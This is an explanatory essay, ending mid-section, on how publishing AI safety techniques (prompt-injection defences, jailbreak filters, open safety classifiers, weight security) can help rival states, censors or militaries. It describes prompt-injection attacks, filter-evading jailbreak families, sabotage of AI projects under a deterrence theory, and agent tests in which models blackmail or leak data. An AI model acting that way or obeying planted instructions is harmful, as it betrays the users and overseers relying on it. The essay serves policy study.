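# Publishing protective techniques for AI systems: effects on other countries and the ethics of disclosure

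## What is a protective technique for AI, and what does publishing one give away?

A protective technique for artificial intelligence (AI) is a method that makes an AI system safer, easier to control or harder to attack, or makes its outputs easier to trace. The companies, universities and government institutes that develop these methods publish many of them as papers, software and data sets. Anyone can download these, including rival states and governments that censor their citizens.

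Most of this work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer trains such a model on a vast amount of text, which produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a request. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others post them online, and anyone can download, run and alter these open-weight models. A safeguard is a protective technique that a developer builds into or around a deployed model to stop harmful use. A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The term "protective technique" is broader than "safeguard" and also covers measures that users never encounter, such as encryption on the server that stores the weights.

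### What the techniques protect

Some techniques protect the system itself. An AI agent (a model that reads web pages or e-mails and acts for its user) may come across text that an attacker has planted, such as an order to send a password to a stranger. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, trained models on simulated cases to favour the user's instruction over the planted one. On the InjecAgent test, the share of successful attacks on one of Meta's Llama models fell from 53.8% to 0.5%. A model's weights also need protecting, since a thief who copies them has the whole model. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, hold that companies must keep their own security measures confidential, but that countries could still work out common standards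 for protecting weights.

Other techniques protect people from the system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones. Developers use it to train chatbots to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Most also use adversarial training, in which they attack the model with jailbreaks and train it to resist them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment involving over 100 experts, says that adversarial training is almost ubiquitous in the most advanced models but that attackers keep finding new jailbreaks that work.

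Tests for dangerous abilities are also protective techniques, because a developer needs to know what a model could do before deciding how much protection it needs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI retrained its open-weight gpt-oss models the way an adversary might and reported that the resulting versions did not reach its threshold for high capability. Such tests are awkward to share because a good set of questions about chemical or biological weapons reveals something about those weapons. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint work on these tests could leak information relevant to national security.

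Watermarks and provenance records help the public tell machine-made content from other content. A watermark is a hidden pattern that software can detect, such as a slight bias in the choice of words or a faint regularity across the pixels of an image. A provenance record is data attached to a file that describes how the file was made. The C2PA specification uses cryptography to bind this record to its file. A determined person can remove or forge both watermarks and provenance records.

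### What a release can contain

A laboratory that publishes can decide what to release, to whom and when, as Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a review of how AI and older fields such as biology and nuclear technology handle hazardous findings. For a protective technique, it could release the idea, the full method, the code, a trained filter model, the test data and the known weaknesses, listed roughly from least to most usable. A filter is the easiest example for seeing what each of these is worth to a developer in another country. It is a second model that checks what users send to a chatbot, or what the chatbot sends back, and blocks anything harmful.

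Knowing that a protective technique works is useful even without the details. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a filter that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, trained from a written list of rules. For example, the rules permit explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, for prizes of up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions at even half the detail of an unguarded model, but the prototype also refused too many harmless requests. A later version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% without the filter. It increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic took these measurements itself,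 but a developer abroad who reads only the summary still learns that the approach works and roughly how much it adds to refusals and computation, and can stop spending money on worse approaches.

With the full method, that developer can start building a filter. A model without any training against harm writes requests and answers for every category in the rules. Software then translates them, paraphrases them and puts them into known jailbreaks. The filter trains on the results, mixed with harmless text so that it does not block too much. The paper also gives the training objective for the part that checks answers. At each point in an answer, the filter estimates the probability that the whole answer will turn out harmful, and the training penalises the error in each estimate, so the finished filter can cut an answer off halfway. Sharma and colleagues say they left out certain details "to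 preserve system security".

Such details can decide whether a defence is usable. An earlier version of the defence against prompt injection always put the simulated attack at the end of the text. Chen and colleagues found that models trained this way ignored the last instruction, even when it came from the user. With attacks only at the end, their Llama model completed 15.5% of harmless tasks on a test of agents that use software tools. When they moved about half of the attacks to the beginning, it completed 84.5%. Someone who knew only the general idea of training on simulated attacks could easily have built the broken version.

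Published code spares other developers the work of turning a description into working software, and the mistakes they could make in doing so. For a filter, it would include the scripts that generate the examples, train the model and score it. Chen and colleagues, at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, published the code for their defence. They applied the defence to Meta's Llama models and to Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which gives some idea of how well such a method transfers between developers' models.

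Publishing a trained filter saves others the considerable work of training their own. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen Team assembled more than 1.19 million examples for its filter and had to use models without safety training to write the harmful ones, because safety-trained models rarely produce them. The team then put the finished filter online for anyone to use, in three sizes and for 119 languages and dialects, so protective techniques spread from China as well as to it.

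OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced a filter that takes even less work to adopt. Most filters have their rules trained into them, but this one takes a written policy along with the text to check, so the user can change the rules without retraining it. A developer abroad needs only suitable computers and a page of rules. OpenAI concedes that the model is slow and expensive to run at scale, and that a filter trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it. OpenAI also kept some of its working knowledge private. When it published a set of policies on teenagers' safety to go with the filter, it noted that they do not reflect the full extent of its internal policies or safeguards.

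Test data lets a developer find out whether a filter works. For English, the Qwen Team largely followed the test settings of an earlier open filter, WildGuard, and used public collections of harmful and harmless requests, including HarmBench and a set from OpenAI. It measured performance by F1 score, which falls both when a filter misses harmful requests and when it flags harmless ones. On seven English collections, the largest Qwen filter averaged 90.0 out of 100, against 87.0 for the best competitor. Public tests also let outsiders check such a claim. The 90.0 average uses the better result from a strict and a loose setting for each collection. With a single setting throughout, the filter averages about 86 by the team's own figures, slightly behind the competitor.

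Publishing a protective technique can also reveal weaknesses in earlier ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two families of attack that got past Anthropic's earlier filter, which judged questions and answers separately. It also described the repair, a filter that reads each answer together with the question that prompted it. Human attackers found 13 serious holes in 695,000 attempts on the old design and 2 in 226,000 on the new one. The rate fell by about half, though with a count of two, chance may account for some of the difference. A developer who reads the paper can adopt the newer design without first building the old one and repeating its failures. An attacker can use the same paper to target developers that still run the old design.

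### Defences, flaws and models

Publishing a defence is different from disclosing a flaw. A defence is a way to protect something, and a second developer can adopt it without making it useless to the first. Disclosing a flaw, or a way to break something, helps an owner who can repair it, but also an attacker who exploits it before the repair. One document often does both. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, could hardly have explained why the new filter reads question and answer together without explaining what went wrong when the old one read them separately.

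Releasing a model's weights is a third kind of disclosure, and it gives others the model's capabilities, including harmful ones. Safeguards built in during training come with the weights, but users can remove them much more easily than they could from a model that stays on its maker's servers. The developer cannot recall the weights or make anyone install a correction. The weights also don't include instructions for protecting the next model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) examined what the makers of open-weight models report about their safeguards and found the documentation sparse. It found no mention of tamper-resistant training methods for any of the models, and nothing in the technical reports about releasing a model in stages or tracing its copies. A foreign developer may therefore have all of a model's weights and know little about how its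 maker tried to make it safe. Anthropic, by contrast, described its filter publicly but kept Claude's weights private. The categories can also overlap. OpenAI's filter, for example, is both a published defence and an open-weight model.

### Readers nobody chose

Once a technique is public, its publisher can't control who reads it or what they do with it. OpenAI suggests mild policies for its filter, such as one that finds posts about cheating on a gaming forum or fake reviews on a review site. But the licence lets anyone use and modify the model, so a ministry can write a policy that finds posts about a strike. The same download could let a small company in a poor country protect its customers with a filter it could never have afforded to build. It could also help a rival state field AI systems that it would otherwise have thought too unreliable to use. Publishing the file makes it available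 to both, so the publisher has to decide whether to release the technique at all, and if so, how much of it.

There are three main positions on publishing protective techniques. Those who would publish argue that a defence protects the most people when everyone has permanent access to it. ROOST, an organisation that promotes open safety tools and worked with OpenAI on the filter, welcomes it in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* as a resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". Those who would share selectively want to choose the recipients, or the parts they release, according to the risk. Bucknall and colleagues make a similar distinction, judging that rivals can cooperate more easily on common protocols and ways of verifying claims about AI systems than on shared infrastructure or tests of what models can do. Those who would withhold can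 appeal to the point, which Wasil and colleagues make about AI research in general, that a laboratory can publish later what it withholds now but cannot take back what it has released.

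## How can a published defence strengthen a rival's AI?

A defence that researchers publish abroad could help a rival state in four ways. It could make the state's models more capable, its weapons and surveillance cameras harder to fool, its censorship more reliable, and its laboratories harder to spy on or sabotage. The evidence is strongest for gains in capability. For the other three, it is clearer how a rival could benefit than whether any has done so.

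### More capable models

Work meant to make AI systems safer sometimes makes them better at other things too, an effect known as capability spillover. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using people's ratings.

A language model that has only learned from raw text continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because the web contains many lists of questions. To turn it into an assistant, developers typically first train it to imitate good answers written by people. People then compare several of the model's own answers to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score preferred answers above rejected ones. In the last stage, the language model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and training adjusts the language model's weights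 to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from changing too much during this stage.

People usually prefer answers that do what the user asked, so this training makes a model more useful as well as better behaved. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) measured the effect on OpenAI's GPT-3. Raters preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the trained model was as large as GPT-3, they preferred its answers 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few worked examples with each request. The small model presumably contained less information than the large one but made better use of it. OpenAI ran this comparison itself, but the gap is wide, and a rival that adopts the method could expect a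 similar improvement without building a larger model.

The American research institute RAND, in *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), describes two less direct forms of spillover. One comes from interpretability, the study of how models work internally. According to RAND, discoveries in this field have inspired more efficient model designs in a few cases. Such designs help developers with few chips, including Chinese companies under American export controls.

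A possible example is H3, a language model design that *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) introduced. Interpretability researchers had described "induction heads", parts of a language model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it then. They seem to help a model learn from examples in its prompt. H3's designers wanted to replace attention, the component most language models use to relate each word to the others, and they based a test on induction heads. They put each candidate component into a two-layer model and checked whether it could recall which symbol had followed a marker earlier in a sequence. Each test used only 5,000 training examples, so they could screen designs with little computation before building anything large. Interpretability research made a modest contribution to H3, since some other test of memory might have worked as well.

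RAND is also concerned that a developer could train a model on a test for dangerous abilities. A test of hacking skill, for example, consists of tasks and a way to score the attempts, which are the same two things needed for reinforcement learning. A developer who uses the score as a reward is teaching the model to hack. RAND presents this as a possibility and cites no developer who has done it.

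RAND also considers the objection that China's skilled researchers will discover most of these methods anyway. It accepts that this is partly true, but argues that even a lead of months could matter, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up. This argument can only apply to new methods, since it is too late to withhold one like RLHF, which has been public for years.

### How closely safety scores follow capability

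RLHF could be an unusual case. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied the wider relationship between safety and capability by comparing the scores of 26 chat models. They took twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, and used the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most as each model's capability score. It captured about 71% of the variation. They then checked how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score. A correlation of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no relationship. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another.

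| What a high score means | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knows everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Gives answers that people tend to prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Resists jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench requests | −0.31 |
| Does not just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacks knowledge relevant to biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

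Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety tests they examined largely measured general capability. They called presenting capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing". On other tests, the more capable models did worse. For example, they were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, and they knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

These figures are only indirect evidence of spillover. They show that more capable models score higher on some safety tests, not that a given safety method makes a model more capable. To establish that, researchers would have to test the same model with and without the method. The figures do suggest where spillover is more likely. Work on pleasing users or getting facts right overlaps heavily with ordinary product development, so publishing it probably helps a rival's products too. Publishing a defence against jailbreaks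 is less likely to help them.

Newer measurements support part of this account. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and kept 48 of the tests for analysis. Model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with one another, though more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. These findings held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, had more in common with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, at least in the accuracy score that companies usually report.

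The relationship is less settled for AI agents. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared the academic knowledge of models from 2024 and 2025 with their behaviour when they can act. Knowledge correlated at 0.60 with success at retail tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When the team expanded the sample from 21 models to about 40, the last two correlations changed to −0.16 and 0.34. Wang and colleagues call their analyses exploratory, and chance could explain both changes. Ren and colleagues had found negative correlations for jailbreak resistance, so the direction of that relationship is uncertain. Neither study found the close positive link that exists for truthfulness or user preference.

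### Weapons and cameras that are harder to fool

A printed pattern on a vehicle can make image-recognition software miss the vehicle or mistake it for something else, even when the pattern would not fool a person. Armies that use such software to find targets and police forces that use it to find faces need models that resist these tricks. Bruce Draper of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* that an attack might make a system misidentify faces or might interfere with systems that detect conventional attacks.

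Draper managed GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), a DARPA programme to develop defences against such attacks. DARPA (2021) announced that the programme's tools were available to the public. The Armory platform lets evaluators test a defence against known attacks under varied conditions. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that predates GARD, supplies both defences and attacks to test them with. The APRICOT data set covers printed patches that fool object detectors in the physical world. Google contributed deliberately broken defences so that researchers could practise finding the faults. A foreign laboratory that downloads all this gets both defensive methods and the means to check whether they work.

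DARPA's tools should help keep foreign powers away from databases and code that may be used in weapons, but any researcher can use them, according to FedScoop's *DARPA releases toolbox to test AI against attacks*. Draper defended this openness in the Open Source Initiative's podcast interview *How to secure AI systems*. He said that GARD was "not a uniquely American project" and that safe American software is of little use if the foreign software connected to it is vulnerable. He also worried about civilian targets, such as self-driving cars that an adversary could crash all over a city. Asked about international friction, he said that open societies do well when individuals have power, and that open tools support that model. This may be right, but it does not establish how much a closed society gains from the same tools.

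The American military has since adapted some of them in HEART, a selection of methods from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox that belongs to a Pentagon collection of AI testing tools. According to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, an online summary of the work, IBM created HEART with the Pentagon's testing programme and emphasised military needs such as drones and surveillance. A foreign army could start from the same toolbox, which is public. HEART is good evidence that such an army would find the toolbox useful, but not that any has used it, and an army that had used it would have little reason to say so.

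If the publishing country's forces rely on fooling an enemy's image recognition, each published defence that the enemy adopts removes an option. RAND expects more robust AI to be used in more military systems and worries that this would make China a more formidable, and possibly more reckless, competitor. The loss is limited partly because GARD's public tools are general, while Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that a related programme deals with the military more specifically. Draper also doubts that any defence will stay perfect, because attackers keep looking for ways around it. A rival that copies a defence still has to keep up with new attacks, although it can also download the public updates.

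### Censorship and the tracing of speakers

In refusal training, the developer decides what counts as harmful. The developer collects requests, marks the ones the model should decline, and trains it to decline those and others like them. The same method can protect the public by blocking requests about nerve gas or enforce censorship by blocking requests about a banned protest. RAND notes that RLHF can train a model to adhere to values such as freedom and equality or to the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party. A filter that takes its policy from the user, as OpenAI's does, can also be used for either protection or censorship.

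A censor would gain most from research that makes refusals more precise. Desai and colleagues found that models which refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. A government that wants its companies to sell popular chatbots that avoid certain subjects would face the same problem, since a chatbot that refuses every question about history will lose customers. A state could ban a subject with little damage to the product if it had a method as precise as Anthropic's filter, which hardly increased refusals in ordinary use.

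Defences against jailbreaks would also help governments censor AI. A citizen seeking a banned account of a massacre can use the same tricks as a criminal seeking a recipe for poison, so training that blocks those tricks blocks them for both. A technique that adds little to a rival's general capability can therefore still considerably increase its control over what people can ask, an effect a publisher would miss by looking only at capability spillover.

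Marks that trace AI content to its source carry a different danger, because they can help a government identify users. A watermark that only shows that a machine wrote a text does not reveal who asked for it. To identify that person, the mark has to contain an identifier for an account, or the provider has to keep records that link each output to a user. Police who found an anonymous leaflet could then ask the provider whose it was. Similarly, a provenance record that names the device or account that made a photograph can help a newspaper confirm that the picture is genuine, but it can also help a government find the photographer. Publishing a scheme with no room for an identifier would lower the risk, though someone with the code might add one.

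RAND's point about Party ideology is based on what the method allows, not on tests of Chinese models. A model's refusal to discuss a political subject would not be enough to show that foreign safety research had strengthened censorship, because the refusal might come from a keyword list or a filter on the provider's servers. Researchers can rule this out for an open-weight model by running it on their own machines, but they would still have to find out whether the developer had learned the training method from a foreign publication or worked it out domestically. The mechanism is convincing, but we don't know how much published defences have contributed. Governments could also block words and websites long before chatbots existed, so these techniques would refine censorship more than make it possible.

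### Laboratories that are harder to sabotage

Measures that keep thieves away from a model's weights also hinder foreign intelligence services. Suppose an American institute publishes a good guide to securing weights and data centres, and a Chinese laboratory follows it. American agencies will then find it harder to learn what the laboratory is building and to interfere with it.

This would matter a great deal if Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, are right about how to keep the peace. They argue that a state with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, could dominate every other state, and that a state that lost control of such a system could endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore disable such a project before it succeeded. They could blackmail insiders into tampering with the weights, covertly degrade the training,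 attack the cooling or power supply, or, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre. A government that expects this has good reason not to try to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The arrangement only works while each side's projects remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues draw a comparison with missile defence in the Cold War, which threatened to upset nuclear deterrence until the superpowers restricted it in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. They favour similar agreements not to fortify large data centres. On this view, a published method that made data centres very hard to sabotage could be destabilising even though it is purely defensive.

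Yet the same work publishes advice on improving security, including layered defences, strict limits on who can reach the weights, and programmes to detect disloyal staff. These measures are meant to stop terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible to keep out a superpower, since trying would take years and drive away the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. They also think that publicly releasing weights that can help build weapons of mass destruction could be far worse than theft by a rival superpower, because nobody could reverse the release and terrorists are more likely than a superpower to use such weapons.

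The main argument for helping a rival protect its models is that other people might steal them. A terrorist group that took a powerful model from a badly guarded Chinese laboratory could use it against Americans. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia contain unsecured uranium and chemical weapons through the Nunn–Lugar programme, because it did not want anyone else to get them. Hendrycks and colleagues cite this precedent to argue that China should safeguard its AI chips, and the same reasoning applies to model weights.

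It is less clear whether security can keep out terrorists without also keeping out a rival state's spies. Hendrycks and colleagues count blackmailed insiders among a saboteur's tools, and a programme that detects disloyal staff will catch some of them. But an intelligence service can use software flaws that nobody else knows about, and computer security does not stop a missile. Ordinary security guidance would probably leave a determined state with ways to stop a rival's project, though those ways could be more violent. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop more cyberattacks against AI projects so that they can avoid physical ones, and better computer security would work against that aim.

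The case for withholding security guidance also depends on an untested theory of deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues liken covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the malware aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment. Stuxnet shows that a state may try to sabotage a rival's strategic programme in secret, but not that fear of sabotage would keep a government from starting such a programme. Someone who doubts the theory has little reason to withhold security advice from rivals, and even someone who accepts it could publish protection against ordinary thieves while keeping back methods strong enough to stop a foreign intelligence service.

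## Did sharing nuclear locks make rivals safer or bolder?

The United States has had to decide before whether to help rivals protect a dangerous technology. In the early 1960s it told the Soviet Union about coded locks for nuclear weapons. In the 1990s and early 2000s it shared more advanced protective devices with Russia but withheld them from China and Pakistan. Historians can explain fairly well why American officials helped or refused, but it is much harder to tell whether the help made any foreign arsenal safer. The fear that protection makes a rival bolder therefore rests mostly on reasoning and formal models.

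### What a lock does

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The soldiers who guard the weapon would receive the code only after the country's leaders had decided to use the weapon. A rogue officer, or a thief with a stolen warhead, can't simply set it off. Early PALs were fairly simple combination locks. Later ones sit deep inside the warhead, and some disable it after too many wrong guesses.

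American officials first wanted the locks for their own weapons in Europe. In 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases and found American bombs on allied aircraft, with very little to stop an ally from taking off with them. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. The bombs stayed, and the locks probably made keeping them there easier to accept. If so, this was a mild case of risk compensation, in which people take more risk because a protective measure has made each risky act safer.

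In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding classes permissive action links (PALs) as security technologies, which guard against unauthorised use, rather than safety technologies, which guard against accidents. An environmental sensing device, for example, is a safety technology because it can distinguish a warhead's normal flight from a fall off a loading truck.

### Why Washington helped some rivals and refused others

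In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan. American officials hoped the Soviet Union would take similar precautions. McNaughton disclosed the idea of the lock and the reasons for having one, but no designs. Any government could learn as much from the speech as the Soviet Union could, so it was closer to publication than to a private transfer.

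Ding examines why the United States did not always help in this way. Most earlier explanations focus on the risks to the helper. Sharing a lock might look like approval of the recipient's weapons and encourage other countries to build their own. The recipient might also handle its weapons less cautiously, and politicians at home might attack any help to a rival. Ding accepts that these risks matter but argues that the feasibility of helping depends on the technology itself.

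A speech or short document can explain a simple device, but a complex one also requires tacit knowledge, the skill that engineers acquire through practice and can't fully write down. They have to know how to fit the device into a particular warhead, test it, and make sure that it won't block an authorised launch. Engineers usually pass on such knowledge by working together, but two groups of weapons scientists can hardly discuss a device inside a warhead without coming close to the warhead's secrets. According to Ding, they need a strong record of technical cooperation before they trust each other enough to share the skill without giving away the secrets. Without that record, a government that wants to help a rival may be unable to do so safely.

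Ding supports this with archives, interviews with senior participants, and four cases.

| Recipient | Period | Technology | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared |

The Soviet case is hard to explain by political relations alone. The United States shared information with the Soviet Union during some of the most dangerous years of the Cold War, yet three decades later it withheld technology from China, with which it was on much better terms. Ding's account fits both decisions, because the Soviet Union needed only an idea, whereas China needed help that involved close contact.

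In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that scientific cooperation between the two countries followed the political opening of the early 1970s and soon extended to nuclear science, nuclear power, and civil nuclear safety and security. China had come late to these fields and was eager to learn. From 1994, scientists from the American and Chinese weapons laboratories also worked together on storing and monitoring nuclear material and on ways to verify arms control. They could do much of this by discussing procedures and general techniques instead of weapon designs. The exchanges ended in 1999, after congressional investigators accused China in the Cox Report of stealing American warhead designs.

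The end of the exchanges fits Ding's explanation, which centres on the fear of exposing weapon secrets. It fits the political explanation equally well, because after the report few American politicians would have defended any nuclear cooperation with China, however simple the technology. Some contact survived or resumed. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes joint work between 2014 and 2020 that built on long relationships between the two countries' scientists and covered subjects such as security against nuclear and radiological terrorism. NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports that official engagement on nuclear security has since broken down.

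The United States' refusal to share locks with Pakistan is weaker evidence for Ding's theory, because several other explanations could account for it. Pakistan had only recently tested nuclear weapons, so help might have looked like a reward. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids the recognised nuclear powers to help other states make nuclear weapons, and officials could reasonably have worried that supplying a device inside a warhead would count as such help. That concern can't explain the refusal to China, which the treaty recognises as a nuclear power. The United States did give Pakistan other help with guarding its weapons, including equipment and training.

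Russia differed from the others in more than its scientists' contact with Americans. The fear of theft that led to the Nunn–Lugar programme also gave American officials an unusually strong reason to help Russia. Ding argues that cooperation between laboratories made this help possible. That may be true, but the same fear also helped to create the cooperation.

Four cases with one helper can't fully separate these explanations. The only basic technology was shared in the 1960s, and the question of sharing complex ones arose after 1990, so complexity and period changed together. The kind of sharing also differed, since the Soviet Union received information while Russia received sustained technical cooperation. Ding makes a good case that complexity can stop a government from giving help it wants to give, but he has less evidence that complexity mattered more than law or politics in any one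 refusal.

RAND concludes from this history that American and Chinese AI experts should build relationships now so that they can cooperate later if needed. That is sensible even if politics explains part of the record, because such relationships are hard to create during a crisis. But the cases concern whether the United States helped, and a government that decides to help still needs to know how the recipient will behave afterwards.

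### The fear about Pakistan

According to RAND, American policymakers feared that a lock, by giving Pakistan better control over launches, would encourage it to hold its weapons at higher readiness and so raise the overall risk. RAND compares this to giving drivers better seatbelts and brakes, which may lead them to drive faster.

A government that fears theft or a disloyal officer can keep its warheads apart from its missiles, as analysts believe Pakistan did in peacetime. A thief would then have to steal from two places, and an officer would need help from others. But assembling the weapons takes time, and an enemy might attack before they are ready. A reliable lock weakens the reason for keeping the parts separate, so the government may decide to store complete weapons that it can fire within minutes.

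Such a government would be safer from a disloyal officer but more exposed to its own mistakes. A PAL doesn't stop a launch that the country's leaders have ordered, even if they ordered it because of a false alarm. With assembled weapons, they would have less time to find out that the alarm was false. Handling and moving complete warheads more often could also cause accidents that a lock does nothing to prevent.

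Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, took the opposite view of new nuclear powers. "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this," he said of the locks in a remark quoted by Ding, naming India, Pakistan, China and Iran. The best argument for his view is that a frightened government will probably assemble its weapons in a crisis whether it has locks or not. That is when unauthorised use would be most likely and a lock most useful. Withholding locks might keep the weapons at lower readiness in calmer years but leave them unprotected during a crisis.

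Nobody can know whether American locks would have made Pakistan safer or bolder, because the United States refused to share them. Pakistani officials have since said that the country developed its own coded locks. If that is true, the refusal at most delayed the outcome that American officials feared. Pakistani officials also reportedly suspected that American locks might contain a hidden way to disable the warheads.

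The Soviet case is also inconclusive, because the Soviet Union had its own strong reasons to keep nuclear weapons under central control and it is unclear how much difference American information made. But it already had a large arsenal in service, so locks could hardly have persuaded it to start deploying one. Formal models of technology races help explain why this difference from Pakistan matters.

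### When more use cancels out the protection

The expected number of accidents is the number of uses multiplied by the chance that each use fails, so protection backfires only if it increases the number of uses by a larger factor than it reduces the chance of failure.

In an invented example, a rival uses a risky system 100 times a year, and each use has a 2% chance of failing, so it can expect 2 failures a year. A published technique then cuts the chance to 0.5%. If the rival still uses the system 100 times a year, it can expect 0.5 failures. If it doubles its use to 200, it can expect 1, so risk compensation has cancelled only part of the benefit. At 400 uses it can expect 2 failures again, and beyond that it can expect more than it would have without the technique. Expected failures fall as long as use grows by a smaller factor than the failure rate shrinks.

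For a catastrophe, the chance of at least one failure may matter more than the average number of failures. If the failures are independent, that chance is about 87% a year at the start. It falls to about 39% with the technique if use stays the same, and returns to about 87% once use has quadrupled.

The sum is based on all failures being equally bad, but a rival that trusts a system more may use it where failures do more damage. The rival might double its uses to 200 but move the system from supply depots to missile defence, where each failure does three times as much damage. The expected number of failures would still halve from 2 to 1, but the expected damage would rise by half.

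It also assumes that the rival knows the true failure rate. But the rival decides how often to use a system based on how safe it thinks the system is. If it thinks the new rate is 0.1% when it is really 0.5%, it might increase its uses tenfold, to 1,000 a year, expecting 1 failure and getting 5. Publishing an exaggerated account of a defence could therefore do more harm than publishing the defence itself.

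The calculation counts only accidents, so it omits deliberate harm, such as a government using a reliable targeting system to attack a neighbour. It also omits the benefits of additional use. If a hospital quadruples its use of a diagnostic system because the system has become safer, it may treat many more patients with the same number of errors.

### What the race models add

The increase in use is an assumption in this calculation. Models of technology races are meant to explain that increase by working out how much risk each competitor would choose to take, given what the others are doing.

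*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; a version appeared in *AI and Society* in 2016) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI works and a 30% chance of a disaster for everyone.

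A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus the enmity between them, *e*. If enmity is 0, it doesn't mind who wins, and if enmity is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. The teams settle in a Nash equilibrium, where each team's safety level is the best one for it given what the others choose.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster with *n* teams and enmity *e* is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. If the teams are bitter enemies (*e* = 1) and μ = 1, the chance is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. With two teams and an enmity of only 0.5, it falls to zero, because neither gains enough from winning to justify the risk.

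The model has no separate setting for shared safety knowledge, but its rules imply what such knowledge would do. Suppose a published technique halves the amount that each unit of safety takes off a team's score. This is mathematically the same as doubling μ. In the example with two enemies, the chance of disaster falls from 50% to zero because a team has less to gain by cutting safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that sharing technologies or discoveries could lower the risk by building trust and reducing enmity. But a publication may reveal how advanced its authors are. If both enemies in the example know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster is about 67% instead of 50%, because the leader cuts safety when it sees a rival close behind. When enmity is low and cutting corners matters more than skill, however, the race can be safer if everyone's capability is public than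 if each team knows only its own.

These teams can't decide to wait, because someone always builds the AI. They can only choose how carefully to build it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, allows competitors to hold back, which changes the effect of safety knowledge.

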